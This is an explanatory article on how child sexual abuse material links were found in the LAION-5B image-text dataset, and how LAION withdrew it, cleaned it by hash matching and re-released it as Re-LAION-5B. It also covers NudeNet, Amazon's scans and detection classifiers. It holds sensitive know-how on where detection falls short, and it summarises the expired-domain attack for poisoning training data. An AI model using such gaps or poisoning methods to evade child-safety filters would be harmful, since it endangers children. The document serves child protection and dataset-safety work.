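# Re-LAION-5B: the re-release of the LAION-5B image dataset after child abuse material was found in it

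## How abuse material was found in LAION-5B and the dataset withdrawn

LAION-5B is an open dataset of about 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Each pair contains an image's web address and the caption that accompanied it online, but not the image itself. The German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released the dataset in March 2022, and parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. On 20 December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researches harm from online technology, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. LAION had taken the dataset offline the day before. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of known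 or suspected material.

### How LAION built the dataset

Models that recognise or generate pictures are trained on captioned pictures, and before 2022 the largest collections belonged to companies that did not share them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how LAION assembled a public one. They took image addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. They kept only images with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They then downloaded the images and discarded very small files and very short captions.

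LAION filtered the image-text pairs mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP turns the image and the caption each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, removing about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. It released the rest in three parts: 2.32 billion pairs with English captions, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine, often product or place names.

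Besides the address and caption, each entry has a few computed values. One of them, p_unsafe, is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. The launch announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), counted everything above 0.5 as unsafe, about 3 percent of each part of the dataset, or roughly 175 million entries in all. LAION kept these entries so that researchers could study them, and left it to users to filter by score. The classifier behind the score agreed with human labels on 96 percent of a 3,000-image test set. If the same error rate held across the dataset, more than 200 million labels would be wrong. Schuhmann and colleagues advised academic use only.

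LAION did try to remove illegal images. For details, it has since pointed to Schuhmann (2021), *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, a post about LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. The filter first used CLIP to flag images as sexual or "unsure", then removed any flagged image whose caption or content suggested a minor. Schuhmann wrote that LAION could not guarantee Common Crawl was free of illegal content, and that the procedure removed many harmless images.

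The same post gives only a rough indication of what the automatic tagging missed. The team labelled 3,456 entries by hand and found twelve sexual images, four of which the automatic tag had caught. Schuhmann did not consider this a problem, because such images made up less than 1 percent of the dataset. However, images that the first stage passed as harmless were never checked for minors.

In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying, but thought several of the filter's categories made little sense because being under age is a legal concept that an image model does not really capture. Thiel also thought a child safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out every known abuse image as it assembled the data.

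### Matching images by hash

That help would have taken the form of hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on the file's exact bytes, so saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes its hash completely, even if the two versions look identical. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so the re-saved photograph still matches the original. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash built to find copies of known abuse images.

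Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are codes computed from files, for known or suspected CSAM. A researcher can check a file's hash against such a list without opening the file. This is close to a necessity in the United States. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that federal law makes it a crime to view or possess the material, and that most research institutions, including Stanford, may not look at it even to confirm a finding. However, hash matching finds only material that somebody has already identified and listed.

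### The Stanford study

The study began with a tip. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, had found an entry in the copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe the exploitation of a child. Thiel told Hendrix that the outside party who reported it had been unable to get anyone to act. PhotoDNA found no match in the sample that came with the tip. But people in the field had been sharing anecdotes about bad captions for some time and nobody had measured the problem, so in September 2023 Thiel began working out how to measure it.

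Thiel recalled that the PhotoDNA service accepted about five web addresses a second. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken some 37 years, so Thiel began with the entries most likely to be abuse material, mainly those with high p_unsafe scores. Microsoft's service fetched each image and compared it with the list, and the Stanford team neither saw nor stored any of the images.

The matching addresses went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully examine such images. They confirmed or rejected each match, or recorded that they could not tell the person's age. An unrelated image would have misdirected the next search, so Thiel started from the confirmed images and used the embeddings to find other entries with similar content. The new candidates then went through PhotoDNA.

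MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one early round, in the first segment of the multilingual part. PhotoDNA matched 27 entries. A search for similar images then produced 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, which more than quadrupled the count for that segment. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared up to eight times. Thiel thought the duplicates especially troubling because repetition in training data reinforces the likeness of particular victims.

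Two more methods covered some of what this left out. Thorn, a child safety organisation, has a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM even if it is not on a list of known material, and Thiel sent its highest-scoring results to C3P as well. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplied cryptographic hashes of known material, which Thiel compared with the hashes stored in LAION-5B's metadata. This comparison cannot detect altered copies, but it needs only the stored hash, so it also works for images that have since gone offline.

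The study found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media, which received the report before publication. The abstract of *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) gives no totals, only "many hundreds" of known instances plus many new candidates that outside parties verified. Press figures varied. 404 Media also mentions at least 2,000 suspected entries in one place, and *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023) reports at least 1,679 illegal images.

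The figure of 1,008 is the most reliable because it is based on outside checks, though LAION (2024) notes that it combines images rated "CSAM" with images rated "likely CSAM". The other 2,218 entries are suspected with varying degrees of confidence. Even the total of 3,226 is only about one in every 1.8 million entries in the dataset.

Thiel nonetheless called the result a significant undercount, for four reasons that IT World Canada quotes from the report. The industry's hash lists are incomplete. Many of the images had gone offline. The team had no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, so it could not check the missing ones. And the "unsafe" scores that guided the search were of limited accuracy, so an abuse image with a low score could easily have been missed.

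Only the second of these reasons, dead links, comes with a number. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30 percent of the addresses checked were dead, and the share was similar in the early round, where 819 of 2,773 candidates no longer led anywhere. Abuse images probably disappear faster than others because people work to remove them, and Thiel put the shortfall from this cause at 30 to 50 percent. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true figure could be two to five times what the study found. That is a guess by someone who knew the data well, and the four reasons support the claim that the study undercounted more than they support his estimate of how much.

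### The withdrawal

LAION (2023) announced the takedown on 19 December 2023. It said it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and was temporarily removing its datasets, "in an abundance of caution", until it had made sure they were safe. It stressed that the datasets contained only links, and defended its original filters as rigorous. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, and it invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters.

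LAION also withdrew the older LAION-400M, although Thiel's scan was of LAION-5B. Google had used LAION-400M to train the first research version of its image generator, Imagen, but never released that version.

After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION wrote at the end of the statement that anyone holding the CSAM data had to delete it immediately under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Article 17, the right to erasure, lets people have personal data about them deleted. Under this argument, the images are personal data about the children in them, so the duty to delete them does not depend on whether the holder has committed a crime. LAION also urged everyone using LAION-5B to delete it or take their own steps to remove suspect links and images.

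According to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*, LAION originally aimed to finish its review and restore the dataset in the second half of January 2024. The review took until the end of August.

### The dispute about warning

LAION has complained that it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication and heard nothing from Stanford in time to prepare. People who find a security flaw normally tell the maker before the public, so that the maker can fix it before anyone exploits it. LAION argues that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, while the links stayed available. Gizmodo says LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report, which is compatible with LAION's account if the copy came from a journalist.

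Thiel told 404 Media that there had been no contact with LAION before the release, and that the report was not meant as "some kind of gotcha". However, the team had reported the images' addresses to NCMEC and C3P, and the images were being removed at their source when the report appeared, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

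Critics say LAION had enough warning. 404 Media found a 2021 exchange on LAION's public chat server in which a researcher asked how the group handled potentially illegal data. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image could perhaps count as illegal, and that LAION had tried to remove such things but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, a user reported a LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face as apparently related to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Champandard called the seven-month delay "highly questionable".

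After Champandard raised the issue publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none. That was probably an honest account of what they had seen, since PhotoDNA also found none in Champandard's sample.

LAION has the stronger case on the narrow question. Its engineers knew of the general risk but had no list of confirmed links, and private notice in the autumn would have let them stop new downloads sooner. LAION's separate failing was that, after accepting in 2021 that abuse links might remain, it released a dataset fourteen times larger the following year without first checking it against the hash lists that child protection organisations already held.

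### Downloaded copies and the legal status of links

Even a warning months earlier would have come too late for the copies already in circulation. LAION had distributed the dataset openly since 31 March 2022, under a licence that let anyone copy and share it. The dataset's documentation, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, estimates that a user with ten machines could download all the images in a week, and adds that LAION kept no archive of them itself. The images were therefore stored by whoever had downloaded them, and LAION could not delete them. The same document states that a picture deleted from a website drops out of LAION-5B automatically. The link does stop working, but any copy downloaded before then remains.

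Thiel had first hoped to find the bad entries and have them deleted from the public dataset. But the hosting sites keep a record of every change, so deleting a few thousand entries would leave a public list of their addresses. Anyone with an old copy could also produce that list by comparing the two versions. By December Thiel had come to think that sites should stop hosting the datasets for download, with perhaps some copies kept for research.

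The legal position was unsettled at the end of 2023. Possessing abuse images is a serious crime, and Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images "absolutely" had some, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. But he also told Hendrix that the relevant laws mostly address deliberate conduct, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied to a thousand illegal files among almost 6 billion.

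The legal status of the links was even less clear. US federal law covers not only images of abuse but also stored data "that can be converted into a visual image" of it. A web address does not obviously count as such data, since it leads to an image only while a server still hosts one, but distributing thousands of working addresses plainly helps people reach the material. 404 Media found no precedent on who is responsible when an automated crawl collects illegal images, and no clear answer on when users of such a dataset would be in legal jeopardy. US online services must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but they don't have to search for it. It was uncertain how rules written for websites applied to a dataset of links.

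## How the links were matched and removed

LAION had to find links to abuse images among almost six billion entries without looking at the images, since fetching one to check it could have been a crime. After the takedown, it deleted every copy of the data it could reach that might contain such links. Between February and April 2024, it compared hashes with lists from outside organisations. LAION's post announcing Re-LAION-5B includes a dated log of this work.

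### Hashes computed for another purpose

The comparison needed hashes of known abuse images, which child protection organisations had, and hashes of the images behind LAION-5B's links. LAION already had hashes of the linked images because of a security problem that researchers had found a year earlier.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with a dataset made of links. The address and caption of each entry stay fixed after publication, but the image is whatever the server sends when a user downloads it. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M. Earlier research had found that a share this small can be enough to plant errors in a trained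 model.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence in which the dataset's maintainer computes a hash of each image and publishes it next to the link. A user's download program computes the hash of the file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. The researchers suggested this to the maintainers of ten datasets, and LAION adopted it for LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B.

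They recommended SHA-256 hashes and reported that LAION's datasets now included them, whereas LAION's post mentions MD5 and SHA-1. The type matters because nobody can convert one type of hash into another without the original file, and the lists from the IWF and C3P, the British and Canadian child protection organisations, consisted of MD5 hashes. LAION could use these lists only because it had computed MD5 hashes of the images in early 2023, while it still had a lawful reason to process them.

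LAION compared the two lists of hashes and marked for removal any entry whose hash appeared on both. Nobody had to open a link to do this. The IWF also supplied hashes of web addresses, which LAION could match using only the text of each link.

The stored hashes can also protect people who download Re-LAION-5B now. A link that was harmless in 2023 may lead to something else today, and a user who checks each file against its stored hash will accept only files that LAION hashed at the time. But the check is optional, and it discards many usable images because resizing or re-saving a picture changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues tested this on an older dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash.

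### Two months of matching

On 20 February 2024 Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told LAION that most of the images the report covered had p_unsafe scores above 0.95, near the top of the scale for sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe content. Thiel supplied hashes for 92 images that scored lower.

Two days later the IWF sent 1.5 million MD5 hashes, which produced only 11 matches. C3P's list of 14 million hashes followed on 20 March and matched 1,129 entries. On 26 March LAION obtained a wider set of 2.2 million hashes from the IWF, covering all three severity categories that the UK uses for child abuse images. This added six matches, and a hash of a web address added one more. Finally, on 24 April, Thiel supplied 3,114 SHA hashes, of which LAION matched 1,714 to entries in the dataset.

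| Source | Hashes supplied | Matches, English part | Matches, other languages | Matches, language unknown | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 459 | 390 | 280 | 1,129 |
| Stanford (Thiel) | 3,114 | 788 | 487 | 439 | 1,714 |
| Sum | about 16.2 million | 1,257 | 880 | 724 | 2,861 |

The three totals add up to 2,861, but LAION's post presents their sum as 2,236, which is the number of links LAION removed. The totals exceed the number removed by 625 because a link that matched more than one list is counted once for each list. At most 18 links could have been on all three lists, because the IWF had only 18 matches, so between 607 and 625 links were on more than one list.

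Stanford's short list accounted for 1,714 of the 2,236 links, and the 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P added only 522. Roughly 1,100 of the Stanford matches were on neither of the two large lists. One likely reason is that Thiel had searched LAION-5B with PhotoDNA, which detects altered copies that MD5 misses. LAION could not repeat that search from its stored hashes, because computing a perceptual hash requires the image.

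C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but matched more than sixty times as many entries, and LAION does not explain why. LAION also cannot say how many of the 2,236 links still worked or led to illegal images, because it never opened them.

### Photos of children that were not abuse images

On 30 May LAION logged a report from Hye Jung Han, a children's rights researcher at Human Rights Watch, who had sent it links to ordinary photographs of children, 41 in a first batch and 358 in a second.

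These pictures were legal, but many made the children easy to identify. Human Rights Watch (2024) described photographs of Brazilian children at births, birthday parties and school events, many from family blogs and video sites where few people had seen them. One photo's caption and embedded information gave the names of a two-year-old and her newborn sister and the exact location of the hospital. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported similar finds in Australia, including a picture whose caption gave two small boys' full names, ages and preschool. The organisation argued that training on such photos helps image generators produce realistic pictures of children, which other people then use to make sexual deepfakes.

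LAION could look at the pictures because they were legal. It found that only some of the 399 links led to private information, but it removed every entry that matched the list. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that the photos it had identified were gone from the new release. Human Rights Watch counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, well above LAION's 399 links, and neither organisation explains the difference. Human Rights Watch had reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of LAION-5B, or fewer than 6,000 entries.

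The two sides disagreed about how much the removal achieves. LAION told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that deleting a link leaves the photo on the public web, where companies can still collect it for datasets that outsiders can't inspect. It urged families to have the original photos taken down. That is sound advice for families who know about the photo, but few parents would have known that a picture on an old blog was in the dataset.

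### The broader filter

If LAION had removed only the links on the lists, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared it with the new version to get a short list of addresses of suspected abuse images and children's private photos. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries as well, which may also have removed links to abuse images that no organisation had listed yet.

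LAION released two versions, which differ in how much they remove:

| Version | Additional entries removed | LAION's figure for the removal | Entries published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | p_unsafe above 0.95 and suspicious keywords | 65 million (1.1 percent) | about 5.52 billion |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | p_unsafe above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0 percent) | about 5.35 billion |

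For the "research" version, LAION removes an entry only if its image scores above 0.95 and a text filter finds suspicious keywords, which LAION based on recommendations from child protection organisations. Requiring the keywords keeps most legal adult material in the dataset, which researchers may need if they study how models handle it.

The 0.95 threshold is based on the matches, nearly all of which scored above it. This evidence is reasonable but partly circular, because Thiel had concentrated on high-scoring entries. The IWF and C3P comparisons avoid this problem because they covered the dataset at every score. LAION also writes that the lowest score among the matches was 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with the 92 lower-scoring images in its own log. The broader filter would have missed those 92 images, so their removal depended on the hashes.

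The 0.45 threshold has a different purpose, which is to remove most sexual content of any kind. It is also less well supported, because LAION chose it by looking at samples from earlier copies of the dataset and gives no error rate. It removes about as many entries as LAION labelled "unsafe" in 2022, but users no longer have to do the filtering themselves. LAION applies the same rule to smaller datasets it derives from the collection.

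The published totals do not quite fit this account. Removing 65 million entries from 5.85 billion would leave about 5.79 billion, but LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167. The sizes LAION lists for the three parts of the "research" version on Hugging Face add up to about that number. LAION does not explain why some 260 million further entries, four times as many as the filter removed, are missing.

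### Cleaning old copies with the diff

LAION wanted people who still held the old dataset to be able to clean it without downloading everything again. They need only the new metadata, which lists the links, captions and computed values. A program compares this list with the old one and deletes every old entry that is missing from the new list, along with any images stored for it. The metadata for the English part of the "research-safe" version is 467 gigabytes, while Carlini and colleagues put the images of the full dataset at several hundred terabytes.

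LAION considers the diff safe to share because it doesn't show which entries came from a hash list. The 2,236 matched links make up about one in 29,000 of the 65 million removals. The person doing the cleaning doesn't need to know which ones they are, since the program deletes every entry listed in the diff. This also removes millions of harmless pictures, a small loss in a dataset of this size.

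Someone who has only a smaller dataset derived from LAION-5B can get the same result by keeping just the entries that also appear in Re-LAION-5B. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues did this in *MONET* (2026) when they built an open collection for training image generators. They began with 2.9 billion pairs from nine sources, including the English part of LAION-5B. Discarding duplicates and small or unattractive images left 121.1 million. They then removed every LAION image whose entry was not in the English "research-safe" version of Re-LAION-5B. This took out 1.29 million images, about 1 percent of those remaining.

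Aubin and colleagues describe all 1.29 million as images that LAION flagged in its safety revision. Some may have been harmless entries that went missing for another reason, given the unexplained gap in the totals. This doesn't affect the cleaning, which removes every entry absent from the new version, whatever the reason.

The researchers then ran three classifiers for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images on what remained and removed any image that at least one of them flagged, which took out another 1.19 million. Finally, they searched for the 100 images most similar to each of a few known unsuitable images and found nothing more to remove. The finished dataset has 103.8 million images, 46.3 million of them from LAION.

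Other researchers later tested 1.5 million of MONET's real photographs, about a fifth of them from LAION, with four safety classifiers (*No Safe Dose*, 2026). Each classifier flagged between 0.9 and 3.4 percent of the images, and 6.1 percent were flagged by at least one. MONET's own scores were 0.5 or lower for all of these images. A flag means only that an image met one classifier's definition of unsafe, not that it is illegal. But the spread shows how much a threshold such as 0.45 depends on the classifier used.

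### Terms of release

LAION published both versions on Hugging Face behind a form. At launch, users had to state their affiliation, agree to use the data for research, and acknowledge that it might contain explicit or disturbing material. In 2026, users still had to share their contact details and accept conditions on the English "research-safe" page, but anyone who did so could get the files. Hugging Face's notice on a withdrawn copy of the original, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the new version.

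Researchers have begun using the new version in place of the old one. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses Re-LAION-1.4B, a selection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, as one of three standard training sets for comparing models that link pictures and text. It was a useful baseline, but models trained on another of the three, DataComp-1.4B, improved faster at classifying images as the computing power used for training grew.

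LAION announced that the datasets are licensed under Apache 2.0, but its Hugging Face page for the English "research" version has listed Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. The conflict has little practical effect on companies because both licences allow commercial use. LAION nevertheless "strongly" advises against using the datasets in industry, and even more so against building finished products on them in their original form. It cannot enforce this recommendation through the licence.

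Companies have already built on the new version. MONET comes from the research group of Jasper, which sells AI marketing software and also released the dataset under Apache 2.0. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, who worked at a company called Supermodel, selected 19 million large images from the English "research-safe" version for *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). They had a model write new captions in a fixed format and used the result to retrain two image generators, one of them Stable Diffusion 2. Both projects published their work as research, but anyone may use MONET in a product. The original dataset came with similar advice, yet companies made substantial use of it to train models they then deployed, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

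## How far the cleaning can be trusted

LAION removed 2,236 links and calls that number an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset. The evidence supports that bound only for links to files that LAION could match exactly to the hashes it received. The evidence does not establish a limit for all abuse material, which includes material nobody had found yet.

In its announcement, LAION first limits its upper bound on the number of suspected links to material "known by our partner organizations IWF and C3P in July 2024". Soon afterwards it drops this condition, puts the number at one to two thousand "and not larger", and says it has refuted claims of "many thousands". Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, was more careful in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, describing the release only as cleaned of links known to the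 two organisations.

### What exact matching misses

The narrow claim is true almost by definition, since LAION compared the lists and counted the matches. But it covers only exact copies of known files, so resized or re-saved versions could remain. LAION's statement that the lists were current as of July 2024 is also doubtful, because the last deliveries from C3P and the IWF in its log are from March.

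LAION's supposed maximum of 2,236 suspected links conflicts with the Stanford study's count of 3,226 suspected entries. 404 Media quotes the study's conclusion that anyone holding the dataset in late 2023 possessed "thousands of illegal images". Outside organisations had validated only 1,008 of the entries, so fewer than 2,236 could be actual abuse images. But LAION's maximum covers suspected links, and LAION does not say what happened to the other suspected entries.

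LAION's results also show how much the large lists missed. LAION says the hashes from the IWF and C3P cover everything the two organisations knew about on the public web, but about half of the removed links came only from Thiel's list.

The overlap between the searches gives a rough idea of what both of them missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If the catches are independent, the total is about the product of their sizes divided by the number of fish in both. Thiel's hashes matched 1,714 entries and the two organisations' lists matched about 1,140, with some 615 in both, which gives a total of roughly 3,200.

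The searches were not really independent. C3P had examined Thiel's finds and may have added them to its list, which would make the estimate too low. C3P also works to get known images taken offline, which would have hidden some of them from Thiel's scan and made the estimate too high. The estimate of 3,200 is therefore rough, but it does not support LAION's claim of "not larger".

Even that estimate leaves out material that neither search could have detected. Thiel found new candidates that outside parties then verified, so some abuse images in LAION-5B were not on any list. Images that went offline before LAION computed its hashes in early 2023 also have no stored hash to compare, unless somebody had kept a copy.

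### How many links were dead

LAION replies that the number of links leading to illegal images is probably much lower than 2,236, because child protection organisations get known images taken down. It reasons that Stanford's 1,008 validated links were live in December 2023 and that, since Stanford used the same C3P information, the other 1,228 matched links are very likely dead.

This subtraction works only if Stanford checked all 2,236 links and validated every live one. Thiel concentrated on entries with high p_unsafe scores, so some of the 1,228 may never have gone through the scan. C3P's staff also could not always tell a person's age, so a live link could go unvalidated.

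There are errors in the other direction as well. Some of the 1,008 addresses may already have been dead, since Thiel's comparison with NCMEC's hashes did not need a working link. More will have gone offline in the eight months before the re-release, after Stanford reported them. LAION's figure implies that 55 percent were dead. Thiel found about 30 percent of all checked addresses dead, but a higher share is plausible for material that people are actively removing. The figure of 1,228 could still be well off in either direction.

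In the same announcement, LAION calls it a "worrying signal" that about a thousand well-known links still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset, and it urges law enforcement to act faster. This also weakens LAION's own premise, because if known material can stay online that long, being on a list is weak evidence that a link is dead.

Dead links reduce the risk that someone will use the dataset to reach abuse images, but they don't remove copies of the images that people downloaded while the links worked and may have used to train models.

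### Gaps in LAION's account

LAION published enough figures for outsiders to check its work, but some of them are hard to reconcile. Of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied in April 2024, 1,400 matched nothing. LAION does not say why, or whether all the hashes came from LAION-5B. If they did, the comparison missed up to 1,400 suspected images that Thiel had already located. The list was nearly as long as the Stanford study's count of suspected entries, which makes this more of a concern but does not show that all the hashes came from LAION-5B.

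LAION says every match had a p_unsafe score of at least 0.95, which can be true only if none of Thiel's 92 lower-scoring images matched. In that case, some of the 92 may remain in the "research" version. If any did match, LAION removed them, but the minimum it used to set its threshold is wrong.

These doubts apply more to the "research" version, where an abuse image with no hash match and an innocuous caption would pass the keyword filter. The stricter "research-safe" version was filtered by classifier score regardless of caption, so the filter would catch most of the images Thiel described, even those whose hashes did not match. It is the better choice for anyone whose research does not require sexual images, though it could still contain abuse images that the classifier scored wrongly.

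The unexplained missing entries, about 320 million in the "research-safe" version, are less worrying, because removing too much does not make a dataset more dangerous. But LAION presents Re-LAION-5B as a dataset for "fully reproducible research", and nobody could rebuild it from an announcement that leaves out the largest removal.

### Reactions to the release

On the day of the release, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements and said the next step was to withdraw models trained on the original dataset. Thiel's praise was informed, but he had supplied the hashes behind most of the matches, so it was not an independent audit.

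Human Rights Watch welcomed the removal of the photos it had reported, seeing it as proof that children's personal data can be removed from a training dataset. But it had reviewed only a tiny fraction of the entries and thought that many more identifiable children probably remained. We can't estimate how many from the photos it found without knowing how it chose which entries to review.

These family photos are harder to remove than known abuse images. The hash lists don't cover them, and a photo of a birthday party gets a low p_unsafe score, so LAION depends on somebody reporting each one. Few people can do that. Human Rights Watch found that many of the Australian photos did not seem to be discoverable through an online search, and one came from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of the site's search results.

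A program that recognises children could look for the rest, but it would miss some too. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared ways of detecting children in two sets of captioned images. The best method found 94 percent of them but needed a lot of computing power. In a dataset of billions of images, missing 6 percent of the children would leave millions of pictures undetected.

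Human Rights Watch also pointed out that it could do this research only because LAION's dataset was open, while datasets that companies build privately go unexamined. LAION makes the same argument for openness, and it is a fair one, because outsiders found both the abuse images and the family photos.

### Searches of other datasets

However, making a dataset public does not guarantee that anyone will check it. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training programs that detect nudity, had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined it in 2025 and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material of minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed identified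 or known victims. C3P sent the site a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there.

C3P found that by then more than 250 academic works had cited or used the NudeNet dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. So abuse images had been used to train the kind of tool that other researchers use to filter explicit content.

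The images C3P found make up about one in a thousand of those in NudeNet, while the links LAION removed make up one in 2.6 million of those in LAION-5B. Much of the difference must come from the sources, because NudeNet drew partly on pornography sites and most of LAION-5B is not sexual. Even if all 2,236 removed links were among the roughly 175 million entries that LAION had labelled unsafe, the rate among those entries would be only one in 78,000.

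The remaining gap may still reflect the sources, or the broader range of material that C3P counted. But C3P also had better search methods. It used image-matching technology on the pictures themselves and had staff review them, whereas LAION compared stored hashes without looking at the images. C3P's total is incomplete too, because it did not search for abuse material it didn't already know about.

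In 2025, Amazon used much looser matching than LAION when it scanned data it had gathered for training AI models. Amazon told Bloomberg that it compared the content with a database of known abuse material, using an "over-inclusive threshold" that yields "a high percentage of false positives" (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star, 2026). Such a threshold makes sense only for perceptual hashes, which can be more or less alike. Amazon removed the flagged content before training, so it will have thrown away many harmless files, but it is less likely than LAION to have missed an altered copy.

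When Amazon reported its matches to NCMEC, the centre called the reports "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the material came from. Amazon replied that it did not have that information. A contact at NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked even the files or their hashes, according to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon.

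The reports also misled the public. Companies file them on a form with a single box for "Generative AI", and Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were counted under that heading. Pfefferkorn complains that for six months the press treated them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated CSAM (abuse material made or altered with a generative model), although Amazon says none of its reports involved such material.

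Loose matching suits dataset cleaning, where a false match only removes one harmless picture. But a false match reported to the authorities wastes investigators' time. A company could avoid much of that waste by removing every near match but sending only reviewed matches to NCMEC, along with the address each file came from.

Amazon has not said how many of its matches were correct, so its figures give little indication of how much abuse material its data contained. Google and OpenAI also told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible CSAM in training data, while Anthropic said it had reported none. NCMEC received only a handful of such reports from companies other than Amazon. Outsiders cannot tell whether those companies had cleaner data or stricter matching, and Thiel called for companies to be more open about how they gather and check their training data.

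### Finding altered and unlisted images

Perceptual hashing would find the altered copies of listed images that LAION's search missed. LAION could have used it if it had stored a perceptual hash next to each MD5 hash in early 2023 and its partners had lists in the same format. Computing those hashes now would mean downloading the images again. LAION can make a smaller improvement without the images by repeating its comparison whenever the IWF and C3P have longer lists.

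Finding material that no organisation has listed requires a classifier, such as the one from Thorn that Thiel used. Until recently, nobody outside the organisations that made these classifiers could tell how well they worked. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM classifier, describing how it was built and how it performs. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with NCMEC on access-controlled data from past cases.

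OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This is good evidence that the classifier finds images that hash lists miss, but it doesn't show how many such images the classifier misses.

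The detection rates in the model card vary widely between racial groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier misses almost four in ten abuse images of Black children. A dataset cleaned with it would then leave those children less protected than others. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other classifiers, but their makers publish no comparable figures.

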